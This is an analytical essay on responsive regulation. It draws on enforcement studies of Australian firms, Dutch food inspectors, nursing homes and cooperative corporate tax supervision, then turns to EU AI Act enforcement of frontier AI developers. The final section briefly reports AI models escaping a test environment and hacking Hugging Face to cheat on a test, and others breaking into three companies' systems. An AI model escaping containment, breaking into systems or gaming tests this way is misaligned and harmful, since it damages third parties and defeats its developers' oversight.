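Escalation can change a firm's conduct only if inspectors carry it out and the firm understands what they are doing. Blundell and colleagues assumed both when they simulated American polluters. Researchers who questioned businesses in Australia and followed inspectors in the Netherlands found that inspectors rarely escalated in an orderly way and that many firms thought inspectors were harsher than intended.

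### Companies under investigation in Australia

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) enforces the law against price-fixing, misleading advertising and similar practices. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) tested both readings of responsive regulation on firms the ACCC had investigated. They measured how the firms perceived the agency's reactions and counter-reactions from the start of an investigation to the end of enforcement.

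On the tit-for-tat reading, firms that resisted should have seen the ACCC get tougher, and firms that cooperated should have seen it relax. Nielsen and Parker found little evidence that this happened. Where it did, they found slight signs of the expected effect on firms' behaviour but none on their attitudes. For the restorative reading, they found clearer evidence that firms that saw the ACCC act restoratively had better attitudes, but these firms did not behave better.

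The restorative result fits poorly with the procedural justice view, in which better attitudes matter because they lead to compliance. It also resembles the result from Australian nursing homes, where directors who felt fairly treated were more satisfied but their homes did not improve more. The tit-for-tat result is harder to interpret because so few firms seem to have experienced that treatment. Part of the reason may be that the ACCC could not fine a company itself and had to go to court, which left few steps between a warning and a lawsuit.

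### Strong, fair or both

The firms under investigation were part of a larger survey, which Parker and Nielsen (2011) used in *The Fels Effect* to find out what big business thought of the ACCC. Allan Fels, who chaired the agency from 1995 to 2003, publicised its cases aggressively. He wanted to frighten companies out of breaking the law and to win public support that would protect the agency from lobbying. Business leaders called the publicity trial by media and said it would destroy their willingness to cooperate.

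Soon after Fels retired, 999 of Australia's 2,321 largest businesses answered the questionnaire. Parker and Nielsen sorted 898 of them into three groups by their opinions of the agency, measured on scales from 1 to 5.

| Average rating of the ACCC | Threatening (46% of firms) | Unthreatening (35%) | Professional (19%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement is likely and severe | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| It understands business and picks the right problems | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
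| It is fair | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| It is accommodating | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| It is willing to change its mind about a firm | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Only the "professional" group saw the agency as both strong and fair, which is how responsive regulation says firms should see a regulator. These firms felt a stronger duty to obey the law than the firms that found the agency threatening, and they were less inclined to resist it or look for loopholes. Parker and Nielsen concluded that seeing the regulator as strong and fair improves both firms' attitudes and their compliance management, which includes whether the board listens to compliance advice and whether managers investigate failures.

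The evidence supports the conclusion about attitudes better than the one about management. The threatening and professional groups expected equally tough enforcement, but their ratings of the agency's fairness differed by more than a point, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of perceived fairness. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they managed compliance. The unthreatening group managed compliance worse than both, although it rated the agency as fairer than the threatening group did.

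The separate results for each opinion support the same conclusion. In the table below, .23 means that a firm one standard deviation higher on an opinion was .23 standard deviations higher on compliance management, after controlling for the other opinions and for differences such as size.

| | Compliance management | Duty to obey the law |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement is likely and severe | .23 | .15 |
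| The ACCC picks the right problems | .05 (not significant) | .22 |
| The ACCC is fair | .02 (not significant) | .01 (not significant) |
| The ACCC is accommodating | .08 | .03 (not significant) |
| The ACCC is willing to change its mind | −.07 | −.09 |
| The firm's own resources | .34 | .14 |

Fear of enforcement did not appear to weaken the sense of duty in the way Fels's critics predicted. Perceived fairness had almost no separate link with either outcome, but managers who think a regulator is fair also tend to think it is sensible, and the analysis can't fully separate the two opinions. For this reason, Parker and Nielsen argue that combinations of opinions matter more than single ones. A firm's own resources mattered more for compliance management than any of its opinions of the ACCC.

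One person in each firm answered all the questions, so the findings link a manager's opinions to the same manager's account of the firm. The measures of resistance and loophole-seeking are also weak. Each combined two questions whose answers were only weakly correlated (a reliability of about .3, where researchers usually want .7).

The businesses were less critical of the ACCC in a confidential survey than their representatives had been in the newspapers. Parker and Nielsen point out that a powerful company may accuse an effective regulator of unfairness to weaken it. An agency that judges its fairness by the loudest public complaints may therefore be measuring lobbying more than managers' views.

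### Dutch food inspectors

The Dutch food safety authority had adopted responsive regulation as official policy, with the motto "hard where necessary, soft where possible". For *'Vis ruikt nou eenmaal zo'* ("that's just how fish smells") (Mascini and van Wijk, 2008), van Wijk accompanied 17 inspectors on visits to 106 businesses and interviewed them before and after each visit.

At a staff meeting, 23 inspectors from two teams considered the same imaginary cases under the same enforcement policy. For one case they proposed 11 different responses, ranging from two warnings to more than €2,000 in fines. One team chose a fine in 86% of cases and the other in 26%. The teams also differed in practice. At a summer festival, one team fined stall after stall while the other, working a different part of the site, mostly gave advice. The teams disagreed about whether restaurants could keep Peking duck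 outside the fridge, and one restaurant owner greeted an inspector by asking which team he was from.

Mascini and van Wijk conclude that responsive regulation wrongly assumes inspectors can agree on which firms are willing and able to comply. Ayres and Braithwaite have a partial answer, because an inspector who starts with persuasion doesn't have to guess a firm's motives. But the inspectors Mascini and van Wijk studied also disagreed about what counted as a breach and how to respond to identical facts. A stallholder who was fined while a neighbour got advice for the same breach could reasonably call the authority inconsistent, even if both inspectors were polite.

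Even inspectors who knew what they wanted to do could not always do it. Some felt obliged to impose fines that they expected to backfire. Others wanted to fine a business but held back because they thought the office that processed fines would reject the evidence. Language was the biggest obstacle. One inspector used gestures to explain to a Turkish shopkeeper how to store perishable food, and left satisfied because the man had nodded throughout. When van Wijk returned the next day, nothing had changed, and the shopkeeper turned out to speak no Dutch.

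Inspectors also struggled to come across as they intended. At a fish restaurant, an inspector chatted pleasantly, made allowances for the business, and then suggested a few small improvements. The owner complained that inspectors always found something to moan about, and said her cold store smelled because fish just smells like that. The owner of a pancake restaurant received mostly advice and one warning, but said afterwards that her relationship with the whole authority had got worse. In the full study, *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, Mascini and van Wijk (2009) concluded that firms tended to see inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors meant to be.

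A single warning can spoil an hour of helpful advice, which is a serious problem for a strategy that mixes persuasion with sanctions. It could even start a spiral in which a firm resents a mild warning and resists, and the inspector takes the resistance as a reason to escalate. The anecdotes can't show how often this happens or whether the resentful owners complied less, since an owner can complain about an inspector and still follow the rules.

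Mascini and van Wijk cite research on several Dutch agencies that had also departed from the pyramid, but more deliberately. The agencies had written it into their policies but set fines mainly by the seriousness, duration and harm of the offence, not by the offender's attitude. Critics such as Karen Yeung, who object to punishing firms for a bad attitude, would probably prefer this practice to the official policy.

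### The compliance trap

An agency can escalate as planned and still seem unfair if the people it regulates don't think the offence is wrong. Christine Parker studied this problem in 2006 by looking at the ACCC's enforcement of the law on cartels, in which competitors secretly agree on prices.

It is hard to deter cartels with fines alone. If a cartel earns its members $20 million and has a 10% chance of discovery, the fine must exceed $200 million to make it unprofitable, and a fine that large might bankrupt the companies and put innocent workers out of a job. Lawyers call this the deterrence trap. Responsive regulation can avoid it by adding a moral message to the fine. If executives feel ashamed of price-fixing, a smaller penalty may be enough.

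A regulator on its own can't make an offence shameful. Agreements between competitors were normal business in Australia before the Trade Practices Act of 1974, and people called them "orderly marketing". When politicians and business people still regard an offence as a technicality, a regulator that condemns it looks vindictive, and the companies can lobby ministers to restrain the regulator. If the regulator settles quietly to avoid that conflict, it confirms their view that the offence isn't serious. Parker named this dilemma the compliance trap.

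The complaints about Fels fit this account. One lawyer said that the ACCC often used "a sledgehammer to crack a nut", and another said that suing a company over a minor breach to send a message had discouraged compliance. Whether the response was excessive depends on how harmful one thinks the breach was. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* proposes that regulators need to be embedded in the communities they regulate before they can bring law and morality into line. That would take years of contact, and improving the wording of penalty notices would not be enough.

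Political support may not be enough to make a sanction seem fair. After miners drowned in the Gretley disaster, the New South Wales government backed the prosecution of mining companies, and nobody saw the offences as technicalities. Managers still felt the convictions were unjust because the people convicted had meant no harm. A sanction therefore has to seem deserved in the particular case as well as in principle.

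### Ritualism in nursing homes

Regulators and firms can also go through every step and achieve nothing. The American nursing home that set trivial goals for its residents is an example of this ritualism, and Braithwaite and colleagues found a more serious problem there. A doctor and a pharmacist had signed medication sheets before anyone filled them in, and for three weeks many residents had been getting their sleeping pills at eight in the morning instead of eight in the evening. An inspector who checked only for signatures would have missed the mistake.

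The design of the rules can affect how closely inspectors agree. In the 1990s American nursing homes had to meet more than 500 federal requirements, compared with 31 broad standards in Australia. John and Valerie Braithwaite argued that inspectors can't check hundreds of rules, so each one concentrates on different items and homes learn to produce the right paperwork. Australia's broad standards made inspectors talk to residents and to each other about the care itself. Braithwaite and colleagues credit this design for the close agreement between inspectors, and report that homes' ratings of themselves also correlated at .88 with the official ones.

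Braithwaite and colleagues drew heavily on English evidence to argue that a pyramid works better when several organisations escalate together, because a care home that resists one of them still has to deal with the others. For instance, a home might ignore an inspector's letter, but not a local council that stops sending it residents. They also wanted regulators to find what a home did well and help it do more of that.

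Australia later lost this advantage. In the late 1990s it replaced the 31 standards with an accreditation system that had 44 required outcomes. In 2016 assessors decided that Oakden, a state-run home in Adelaide, met all 44. The following year, after families exposed abuse and neglect there, the state government announced that it would close the home. A royal commission on aged care reported in 2019 that regulation did not adequately deter poor practice and often failed to detect it. The commission's final report in 2021 called for a stronger regulator.

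Under a new Aged Care Act that took effect in November 2025, the regulator registers providers, supervises them more closely as the risk to residents rises, and can seek financial penalties or revoke a registration. Escalating according to risk instead of attitude should help with a provider that, like Pike River, is always polite but never improves. It won't prevent ritualism if providers respond to closer supervision with more paperwork.

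### Repairing the theory

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, accept that the pyramid improved on a simple choice between punishment and persuasion, but object to escalating one step at a time. An agency facing a possible catastrophe may have to start near the top. If an agency already knows that a problem comes mainly from firms that ignore advice, starting with advice wastes time. De-escalating is also difficult, because punishment can damage the relationship on which persuasion depends.

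They also point out that many firms respond more to competitors or to the culture of their industry than to the regulator. They propose that regulators respond to five things besides a firm's compliance:

- the firm's attitudes and way of working
- the institutions around the regulator, such as other agencies and its political masters
- the ways in which different enforcement tools help or undermine each other
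- the regulator's own results
- changes in any of these

Sea fishing, one of seven areas of British enforcement they studied, shows why they thought the pyramid was incomplete. Boats could land their catch at many places along the coast, inspectors saw only a small proportion of them, and the quota system relied on crews to report their own catches. The number of undetected offences was "impossible to determine". The pyramid doesn't apply to a skipper who under-reports his catch and never meets an inspector, so the agency needs a better way of finding offences before it considers how to escalate.

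The advice is sensible but demanding. A small agency could spend much of its budget analysing firms, institutions and its own performance, and Baldwin and Black acknowledge the concern that their approach may be too much for real regulators. In addition, 23 Dutch inspectors could not agree on one case under the existing policy, and adding five considerations might make their decisions even less consistent by giving them more to disagree about.

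### Does poor delivery count against the theory?

*Responsive regulation in practice*, a 2020 review by Jeroen van der Heijden of Victoria University of Wellington, is the broadest attempt to find out whether responsive regulation works. From 1,012 articles, he found 30 based on direct observation of its performance, covering 24 separate examples. Responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in eight and worse in six. In the other ten, either the result depended on how officials applied it and how firms experienced it, or there was no clear difference. Few of the studies measured the size of the effect, so the count gives little indication of how much a regulator stands to gain or lose.

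According to the review, inspectors need training and guidance to use their discretion, and firms need to hear in advance what escalation will involve. There is evidence that inspectors become less arbitrary when they review each other's decisions, so this practice might have helped the two Dutch teams. Some regulators have done well by reversing the order. In the Chinese province of Jiangsu, officials enforced new energy-efficiency rules formally at first. This showed firms that the rules were real and made clear what they had to do. Officials became more flexible once they knew which firms were willing to comply.

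Defenders of responsive regulation can say that in most of the failures, regulators didn't practise it. Nielsen and Parker could hardly test tit-for-tat fully on an agency that seldom used it, and an inspector who lectures a shopkeeper in a language the shopkeeper doesn't speak has not tried persuasion. These cases don't refute the theory's claim about how firms respond to dialogue followed by escalation, because they didn't test it.

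But Ayres and Braithwaite also meant their theory as advice, so it has to work for the inspectors who will apply it. Suppose that proper escalation raises compliance by 15 percentage points, but inspectors manage it with only one firm in five, and their inconsistency lowers compliance among the rest by 5 points. Compliance would then fall by 1 point on average (0.2 × 15 − 0.8 × 5). A cruder policy that raised compliance by 3 points everywhere would be better, even though the theory was right about how firms respond to proper escalation.

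A failure therefore counts against the advice only if an ordinary agency couldn't fix it. Agencies can afford interpreters and training. Discretion is a more basic problem, because inspectors need it to adapt to each firm. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that the pyramid appealed to practitioners partly because it endorsed the professional autonomy they wanted. That autonomy also let two teams treat the same festival in opposite ways.

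In *Street-Level Meta-Strategies*, John Braithwaite also defends a looser version of the theory, which treats responsive regulation as a way of moving between strategies rather than as one strategy among others. This version is consistent with the success of Jiangsu's officials, who started with formality, but if measures in any order can count as responsive, no result could count against the theory. A useful test would need a fixed version. An agency could train some of its offices, chosen at random, to escalate in set steps, have the others use a simple scale of penalties, and compare compliance across all the firms, including those whose inspectors applied their approach incorrectly.

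## Cooperative tax supervision of large companies

Dialogue backed by escalation should have a better chance of working in the tax supervision of a country's largest companies than in most other settings, because the companies are few, rich and well advised, and officials deal with them every year. Dutch food inspectors, by contrast, had to deal with many small businesses, and some of the owners couldn't understand the inspectors.

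Tax is also a hard test for the procedural justice view. Every dollar of tax that a company avoids is a dollar of profit, so even a tax director who respects officials has a financial reason to avoid tax. According to the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), large corporate groups all register for tax, file their returns (some after reminders) and generally pay on time. The disputes are over how much they owe, usually in "grey areas" such as transfer pricing, the setting of prices that companies in the same group charge each other. A mining company that sells ore cheaply to its own subsidiary in a low-tax country moves profit there. The price should be what independent companies would have agreed, but often nobody knows exactly what that is.

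### The Australian compliance model

The ATO was an early adopter of responsive regulation. Between 1996 and 1998, a task force on the cash economy, where businesses hide income by taking payment in cash, developed the ATO's compliance model. Braithwaite and Job, in *The Theoretical Base for the ATO Compliance Model*, trace the model to the enforcement pyramid and to Valerie Braithwaite's motivational postures. The ATO later applied it to large corporations.

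The ATO's *Compliance model* is a pyramid with four levels, which match the official response to the taxpayer's attitude.

| Taxpayer's attitude | ATO's response |
|---|---|
| Willing to do the right thing (base) | Make it easy to comply |
| Trying to comply but not always succeeding | Help the taxpayer to comply |
| Unwilling, but will comply under scrutiny | Deter by detecting violations |
| Decided not to comply (top) | Use the full force of the law |

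Officials are also supposed to ask what causes the taxpayer's attitude, such as conditions in its industry. For example, a builder might hide cash income because every competitor does, and auditing that one builder would then change little.

The model fits a builder better than a multinational, because a large company may be scrupulous about its employees' payroll tax, careless about sales tax and aggressive about transfer pricing in the same year. Officials who assume the whole company has one attitude will be too harsh on some of its conduct or too soft on the rest.

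### Murphy's studies of individual taxpayers

Kristina Murphy's research on Australian taxpayers supports the view that unfair enforcement backfires, but she studied individuals, not firms. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) had cracked down on mass-marketed tax schemes and sent amended tax bills to 42,000 people who had invested in them. Most resisted paying. *An examination of taxpayers' attitudes towards the Australian tax system* compares survey responses from 2,301 of the investors and 2,040 other taxpayers. The investors were more disillusioned with the tax system, more hostile to the ATO and more likely to resent paying tax.

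The comparison doesn't show that unfair treatment caused the hostility, since the investors had also received unexpected bills. Murphy's interviews with 29 investors for *Procedural justice and tax compliance* provide more direct evidence. Many of them had defied the ATO's demands because they thought its procedures were unfair. Murphy's *Regulating more effectively* then used repeated surveys to argue that threats can undermine the ATO's legitimacy, which affects whether people comply later. Those taxpayers were middle-income individuals, and the 359 tax offenders whom Murphy, Bradford and Jackson (2016) surveyed three times for *Motivating compliance behavior among offenders* were also individuals.

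Murphy's findings are good grounds for treating citizens fairly but weak evidence about what a bank or a mining company would do. An investor who feels cheated can simply refuse to pay, while a company's tax director answers to a board, takes advice from lawyers and may have moved to another company before the dispute ends.

### Trust and power

Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl (2008), in *Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance*, proposed a "slippery slope" framework that combines deterrence with trust. When taxpayers don't trust the authority and it has little power to catch them, they evade tax whenever it pays. The authority can raise compliance by becoming more powerful, which produces enforced compliance, or by earning more trust, which produces voluntary compliance. Power and trust also interact, so an authority could lose trust by using its power clumsily or gain other taxpayers' trust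 by catching cheats.

*Trust, Power, and Tax Compliance* tested the framework with a questionnaire answered by 476 self-employed taxpayers and found support for its main assumptions. Self-employed people resemble firms more than employees do, but most have no tax department. Their answers may also not match their actual behavior.

The kind of compliance matters in large-company tax because officials need companies to tell them about doubtful transactions they have missed. A company that complies only because officials force it to will answer their questions, but it has no reason to mention those transactions.

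### The exchange of disclosure for certainty

Cooperative compliance gives companies a reason to volunteer information, such as a manufacturer's plan to sell a patent to its foreign subsidiary. *Cooperative compliance, tax control frameworks and perceived certainty about the tax position* quotes a description of it as "transparency in exchange for certainty".

1. The company's internal controls flag the sale as a tax risk, so the tax director hears of it in time.
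2. Before filing the tax return, the director tells officials about the sale and the price, even if the law doesn't require this.
3. The officials ask for evidence and give their view while the facts are fresh.
4. If they accept the price, the company files its return on that basis and can expect no later dispute about it. If they don't, both sides know exactly what they disagree about and can take that one point to court.

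Early certainty is valuable because ordinary audits are slow. Accounting Today's *GAO Finds IRS Corporate Tax Compliance Goals Vague* reports that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) takes four years on average to audit a large corporation's return, and appeals can add years. In two surveys of large Dutch organisations, those with a greater need for certainty had better internal tax controls. This need gave them a practical reason to take part in cooperative supervision, whether or not they thought officials were fair.

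Under cooperative supervision, a company may have to give up profitable tax planning. Suppose a doubtful deduction would save it $10 million. If it doesn't disclose the deduction, there is a 30% chance that officials will examine it. If they reject it, the company repays the $10 million plus a 25% penalty. If the company discloses the deduction, officials will certainly examine it but will not charge a penalty.

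| Chance that officials who examine the deduction reject it | Average saving if the company keeps quiet | Average saving if it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9.6 million | $9.0 million |
| 90% | $6.6 million | $1.0 million |

Disclosing the strong claim costs $0.6 million on average, which may be worth paying to avoid years of uncertainty, but disclosing the weak one costs $5.6 million. A company that cared only about money could therefore disclose its strong claims, hide its weak ones and still seem cooperative. If officials were certain to examine the deduction anyway, disclosure would be more profitable in both cases, because keeping quiet would gain the company an average of $8.75 million on the strong claim and lose it $1.25 million on the weak one. The bargain works best when a company trusts officials to honour it and expects them to find what it hides.

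### Horizontal monitoring in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax administration began its form of cooperative supervision, "horizontal monitoring", in 2005 as a project for large companies. Leiden Law Blog's *Promotion of tax compliance* explains that the project sorted taxpayers by risk, so that officials could spend less time on low-risk taxpayers and pursue high-risk ones by traditional means. A company that joins signs a covenant committing both sides to trust, mutual understanding and transparency.

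A committee later evaluated the approach in *Tax supervision: Flexible when possible, strict where necessary*, published by the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration. In *The cooperative approach to corporate tax compliance*, Siglé, Goslinga and colleagues (2022) cite the committee to support their point that authorities had adopted cooperative methods without thoroughly assessing the effects on revenue and compliance.

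Siglé and colleagues made one of the few serious attempts at such an assessment. The tax administration selected 274 companies from about 7,000 of the country's largest. An outside agency surveyed their tax managers, promising that the authorities would never learn who gave which answers. Officials then audited the companies' returns for the research. Selection bias, which distorts most enforcement studies, was much less of a problem because the authority had not picked these companies for looking suspicious. The sample deliberately overrepresented companies with covenants, but a check on a randomised sample gave similar results.

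The analysis covered 169 companies, 47 of which had signed a covenant. Auditors corrected the corporate income tax returns of 59% of the companies and the value added tax (VAT) returns of 57%. Where they corrected income tax, they added €1.8 million to taxable income on average.

Managers who felt fairly treated reported a much better working relationship with the authority. The table shows how perceived fairness, the working relationship and covenants were linked to the size of income tax corrections. A negative number means smaller corrections, and so better compliance.

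| | Simple correlation | After controlling for the others and for company differences |
|---|---|---|
| Good working relationship | −.05 | −.27 |
| Perceived fairness | .09 | .29 |
| Signed a covenant | −.12 | −.12 |

None of the simple correlations is statistically significant. In the fuller analysis, a better relationship was associated with smaller corrections, as supporters of cooperation would hope. But when Siglé and colleagues held the relationship constant, greater perceived fairness was associated with larger corrections (.29). Fairness was also indirectly associated with smaller corrections, through the better relationship (.62 × .27 = .17). Combining the two leaves a small net association between fairness and larger corrections, of about .12.

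Siglé and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the direct link. Managers might rate officials as fair when those officials have accepted generous claims, which the more thorough research audits then rejected. The link might also be a statistical artefact. Companies' ratings of fairness and of the relationship were correlated at .61, so there were few cases in which the two differed, and both links are statistically significant only when the analysis tries to separate them. Either way, the study doesn't show that companies pay more of the tax they owe when their managers feel fairly treated. Glicksman and Earnhart's results for chemical plants are a reason for similar caution.

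The relationship was not linked to VAT corrections. Siglé and colleagues suggest this is because senior managers handle income tax and relations with the authority, while VAT is handled by automated systems and staff who never meet an official. This fits the idea that goodwill affects only the decisions of the people who feel it.

Companies with better internal tax controls had fewer corrections to both taxes, but the amounts corrected were not smaller. Controls may catch honest mistakes but miss deliberate decisions by senior managers. More cynically, Siglé and colleagues also suggest that good controls may help a company hide what it has done on purpose. Three of the four researchers worked for the tax administration, which makes it more reassuring that they reported these awkward results.

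### The US Compliance Assurance Process

The IRS started its Compliance Assurance Process in 2005. Companies with assets of $10 million or more could volunteer to settle tax issues with examiners before filing their returns.

In 2013 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) reported in *The Compliance Assurance Process Has Received Favorable Feedback* that participants liked the programme, but that the IRS had no plan for testing whether its benefits justified its costs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found that the IRS had not evaluated whether the programme was meeting its goals. Companies' approval is poor evidence that it was, since they would like quicker audits whether or not they paid the right tax.

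TIGTA also found that examiners in the programme generated $2,939 for every $8,448 that examiners generated from traditional audits, or about a third as much. The lower figure could be a sign of success, because an examiner who persuades a company to drop a doubtful claim before it files has nothing to correct afterwards. The programme may also have attracted companies that already complied, or its examiners may have been too lenient. The revenue figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

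TIGTA recommended a proper evaluation and suggested that the IRS consider charging companies a fee. A fee would recover some costs but might deter companies with less to gain from certainty.

### Justified trust in Australia

The ATO has moved from taking cooperation on trust to asking for proof. Under "justified trust", which began in 2016, a company earns lighter supervision by giving officials evidence that it has paid the right amount of tax. The ATO's *Top 100 engagement* (2026) describes four things that reviewers examine:

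- whether the company has a sound system for managing tax risks and uses it
- whether it has entered into any of the arrangements that the ATO has publicly warned about
- whether it has correctly taxed large, new or unusual transactions
- why its taxable profit differs from the profit in its accounts

According to the ATO's *Top 100 income tax assurance program* (2025), a company needs more than a written policy to get the best rating on risk management. Someone independent must test its controls, and the company must give the ATO the results. For a high overall rating, reviewers must be satisfied about more than 90% of the company's tax and economic activity, and the company must also meet seven conditions. The ATO then generally stops checking matters it is satisfied about, but it keeps watching for new transactions and repeats the review every four years.

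The ATO publishes the ratings without naming the companies. The "top 100" are the largest taxpayers, and in 2026 they belonged to 82 corporate groups. These groups paid 37% of all corporate income tax, according to tax returns for 2024. The next tier is the "top 1,000". The latest figures come from the ATO's *Ratings tables for the Top 100 findings report* (2026) and *Top 1,000 income tax assurance* (2026).

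| Income tax rating | Top 100, June 2025 | Top 100, June 2026 | Top 1,000, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: satisfied that the company paid the right tax | 64% | 62% | 30% |
| Medium: satisfied about some areas only | 19% | 20% | 59% |
| Low: specific concerns | 13% | 15% | 11% |
| Not rated | 4% | 3% | none |

In 2019 only 6% of the top 100 had a high rating. The share fell slightly in the latest year, but this is not a concern because the number of companies with a high rating rose from 55 to 57 while the group grew from 85 to 92. High ratings were much more common among financial companies (17 of 18) than among those in wholesale, retail and services (17 of 34).

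Among 466 of the top 1,000 companies that officials had reviewed more than once, the share with a high rating rose from 25% to 35% and the share with a low rating fell from 10% to 7%. The ATO attributes the improvement to better risk management and says companies dealt with problems found at the earlier review. But companies also learn what reviewers want to see. A company that documents an old transaction more thoroughly can improve its rating without paying more tax.

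Ritualism is a danger here too. A company can get the middle rating for risk management partly because its board has promised to test its controls. The ATO expects companies to keep these promises and says it may lower their rating if they don't.

The ratings can't show whether cooperation makes companies comply, because cooperation is one of the seven conditions for a high rating. A company that pays the right tax but obstructs its reviewers can't get one. The ratings also can't separate the effects of trust and power, because companies that cooperate with reviewers know that the alternative is enforcement. The ATO set up a Tax Avoidance Taskforce in the same year as justified trust, and it gives the taskforce most of the credit for improvements in voluntary compliance. Accounting Times' *ATO rakes in $4.5bn from compliance actions as profit shifting focus continues* reports 127 active audits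 of public and multinational businesses, and new liabilities of A$4.11 billion in 2024–25.

### Unequal treatment and self-selection

A company that the tax authority trusts gets quicker answers and fewer audits than one it distrusts. *Risk Assessment in a Co-operative Compliance Context* (de Widt and Oats, 2017) describes this contrast between "light touch" and intensive supervision in both the Netherlands and Britain. Critics can object that taxpayers under the same law should face the same scrutiny. Smaller competitors may also be unable to afford the controls and specialists that earn a company the light touch.

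Supporters can argue that a trusted company and a less trusted one owe the same tax on the same facts, and only the amount of checking differs. An authority has to check some taxpayers more than others, and past conduct is a better basis for choosing them than chance or a good impression. But this defence depends on the quality of the evidence. If officials relax because a company seems open, they may accept claims that they would reject from another company, and two companies with the same facts will pay different amounts. Close relations also carry a risk of capture. Justified trust reduces both problems because the authority asks for proof and reviews the largest companies every year and others at least every four years.

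Companies with little to hide have the most reason to join a voluntary programme, so participants should look more compliant even if the programme changes nothing. In the Dutch study, companies with covenants reported being much more transparent (a correlation of .52), but their income tax corrections were only slightly smaller, and the difference could be due to chance. This is disappointing because self-selection should have made the difference larger, although 47 companies are too few to rule out a real benefit.

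Justified trust avoids part of the problem because the ATO chooses which companies to review. But companies still choose what to disclose before they file. Companies with a high rating make up 62% of the top 100 but account for about 75% of early disclosures, so on average they disclose nearly twice as often as the others. As the example of the doubtful deduction would suggest, the companies whose disclosures the ATO most needs are the ones that disclose less often.

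### Measuring compliance when the correct tax is in dispute

Compliance is harder to establish for a transfer price than for a guard on a quarry's conveyor belt, which the inspector and the owner can both see. Officials and the company may each have a reasonable case about the price until a court decides, and most disputes never reach court. An audit correction may therefore reflect a violation or only the officials' side of a dispute, and a lack of corrections may mean that the company complied or that officials gave way.

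The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) tries to measure compliance across all large companies by estimating the tax gap, the difference between the tax they owe by law and the tax they pay. According to the ATO's *Latest estimate and trends for large corporate groups income gap* (2026), the gap was 5.7% in 2023–24 before ATO action and 3.7% afterwards, down from 6.8% and 4.3% in 2015–16. The decline was not steady, and the gap before ATO action reached 8.9% in 2018–19.

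These tax gap estimates are least informative about the matters that cooperative compliance is meant to settle. According to the ATO's *Methodology for estimating large corporate groups income gap* (2025), they leave out cases where the ATO and a company hold different but reasonable views of the law. A cooperative programme might therefore resolve hundreds of such cases without changing the estimated gap.

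The estimates also assume part of what an evaluator would want to test. Of the A$3.7 billion gap that remained after enforcement in 2022–23, about A$2.4 billion was an allowance for errors that nobody had found. The ATO makes a smaller allowance for tax covered by its justified trust reviews, which is sensible if the reviews are thorough. But as reviewers approve more tax, the estimated gap will tend to shrink even if companies don't change their behaviour, so a falling gap can't show that the trust was justified. Revisions add to the uncertainty. The ATO put the 2014–15 gap after enforcement at 4.9% in 2020 and at 6.2% in 2022, a bigger change than the total improvement since 2015–16.

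Uncertain law also makes cooperation harder to define. *Responsive Regulation and the Uncertainty of Tax Law* (2007) called for the ATO to reconsider its cooperative model for this reason. If officials think cooperation means accepting their reading of the law, they will give a lower rating to a company that goes to court in good faith, even though the company may turn out to be right. The ATO says that companies with low ratings typically have numerous and complex disputes with it, and it lists behaviour it perceives as uncooperative among the obstacles to a high rating. Some of these companies are probably aggressive avoiders, but others may simply disagree with the ATO more often.

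An evaluator can still measure how long companies wait for an answer, what disputes cost both sides, and how often returns contain obvious mistakes, all without knowing the correct tax. The most useful measure might be how often companies fail to disclose risky transactions. An authority could audit a random sample of companies, using staff who don't know which ones have agreements, and count the risky transactions each failed to disclose. Officials and a company can usually agree on whether the company disclosed a patent sale, even if they may never agree on how much tax is due on it.

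## What the evidence means for regulating frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the limit of current capability, resemble large corporate taxpayers in that they are few, can afford good lawyers, and know far more about their own affairs than officials do. The European Union has begun to test whether dialogue backed by sanctions works on them. Its AI Act sets rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces those rules. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and AI acting outside human control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

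### Dialogue as the first tool

The obligations began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, AI Office staff met providers to discuss their safety practices. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for when dialogue is not enough. Most providers of the most advanced models signed a Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the rules. According to EUbusiness, officials planned to work especially closely with providers that followed it.

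On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, impose a fine, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. As in an enforcement pyramid, the Commission plans to talk to developers first and keep severe measures in reserve, though it doesn't use that term and need not use the powers in order.

Before August, EU officials needed developers' consent to examine a model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. In a story carried by KFGO, a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was "proactively offering" access, while talks with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had not got that far. Anthropic also offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

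*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes supervision in this period as "very cooperative". Mätzler, who wrote it, is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, and providers would probably describe a lenient regulator the same way.

### From voluntary reports to formal questions

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet through a flaw in another company's software, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models did it to cheat on the test. Days later, Anthropic said its models had broken into the systems of three companies during tests. Both developers told the European Commission before the public. One official said the Commission would see whether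 it needed "to follow up more formally", according to a report carried by Euronext.

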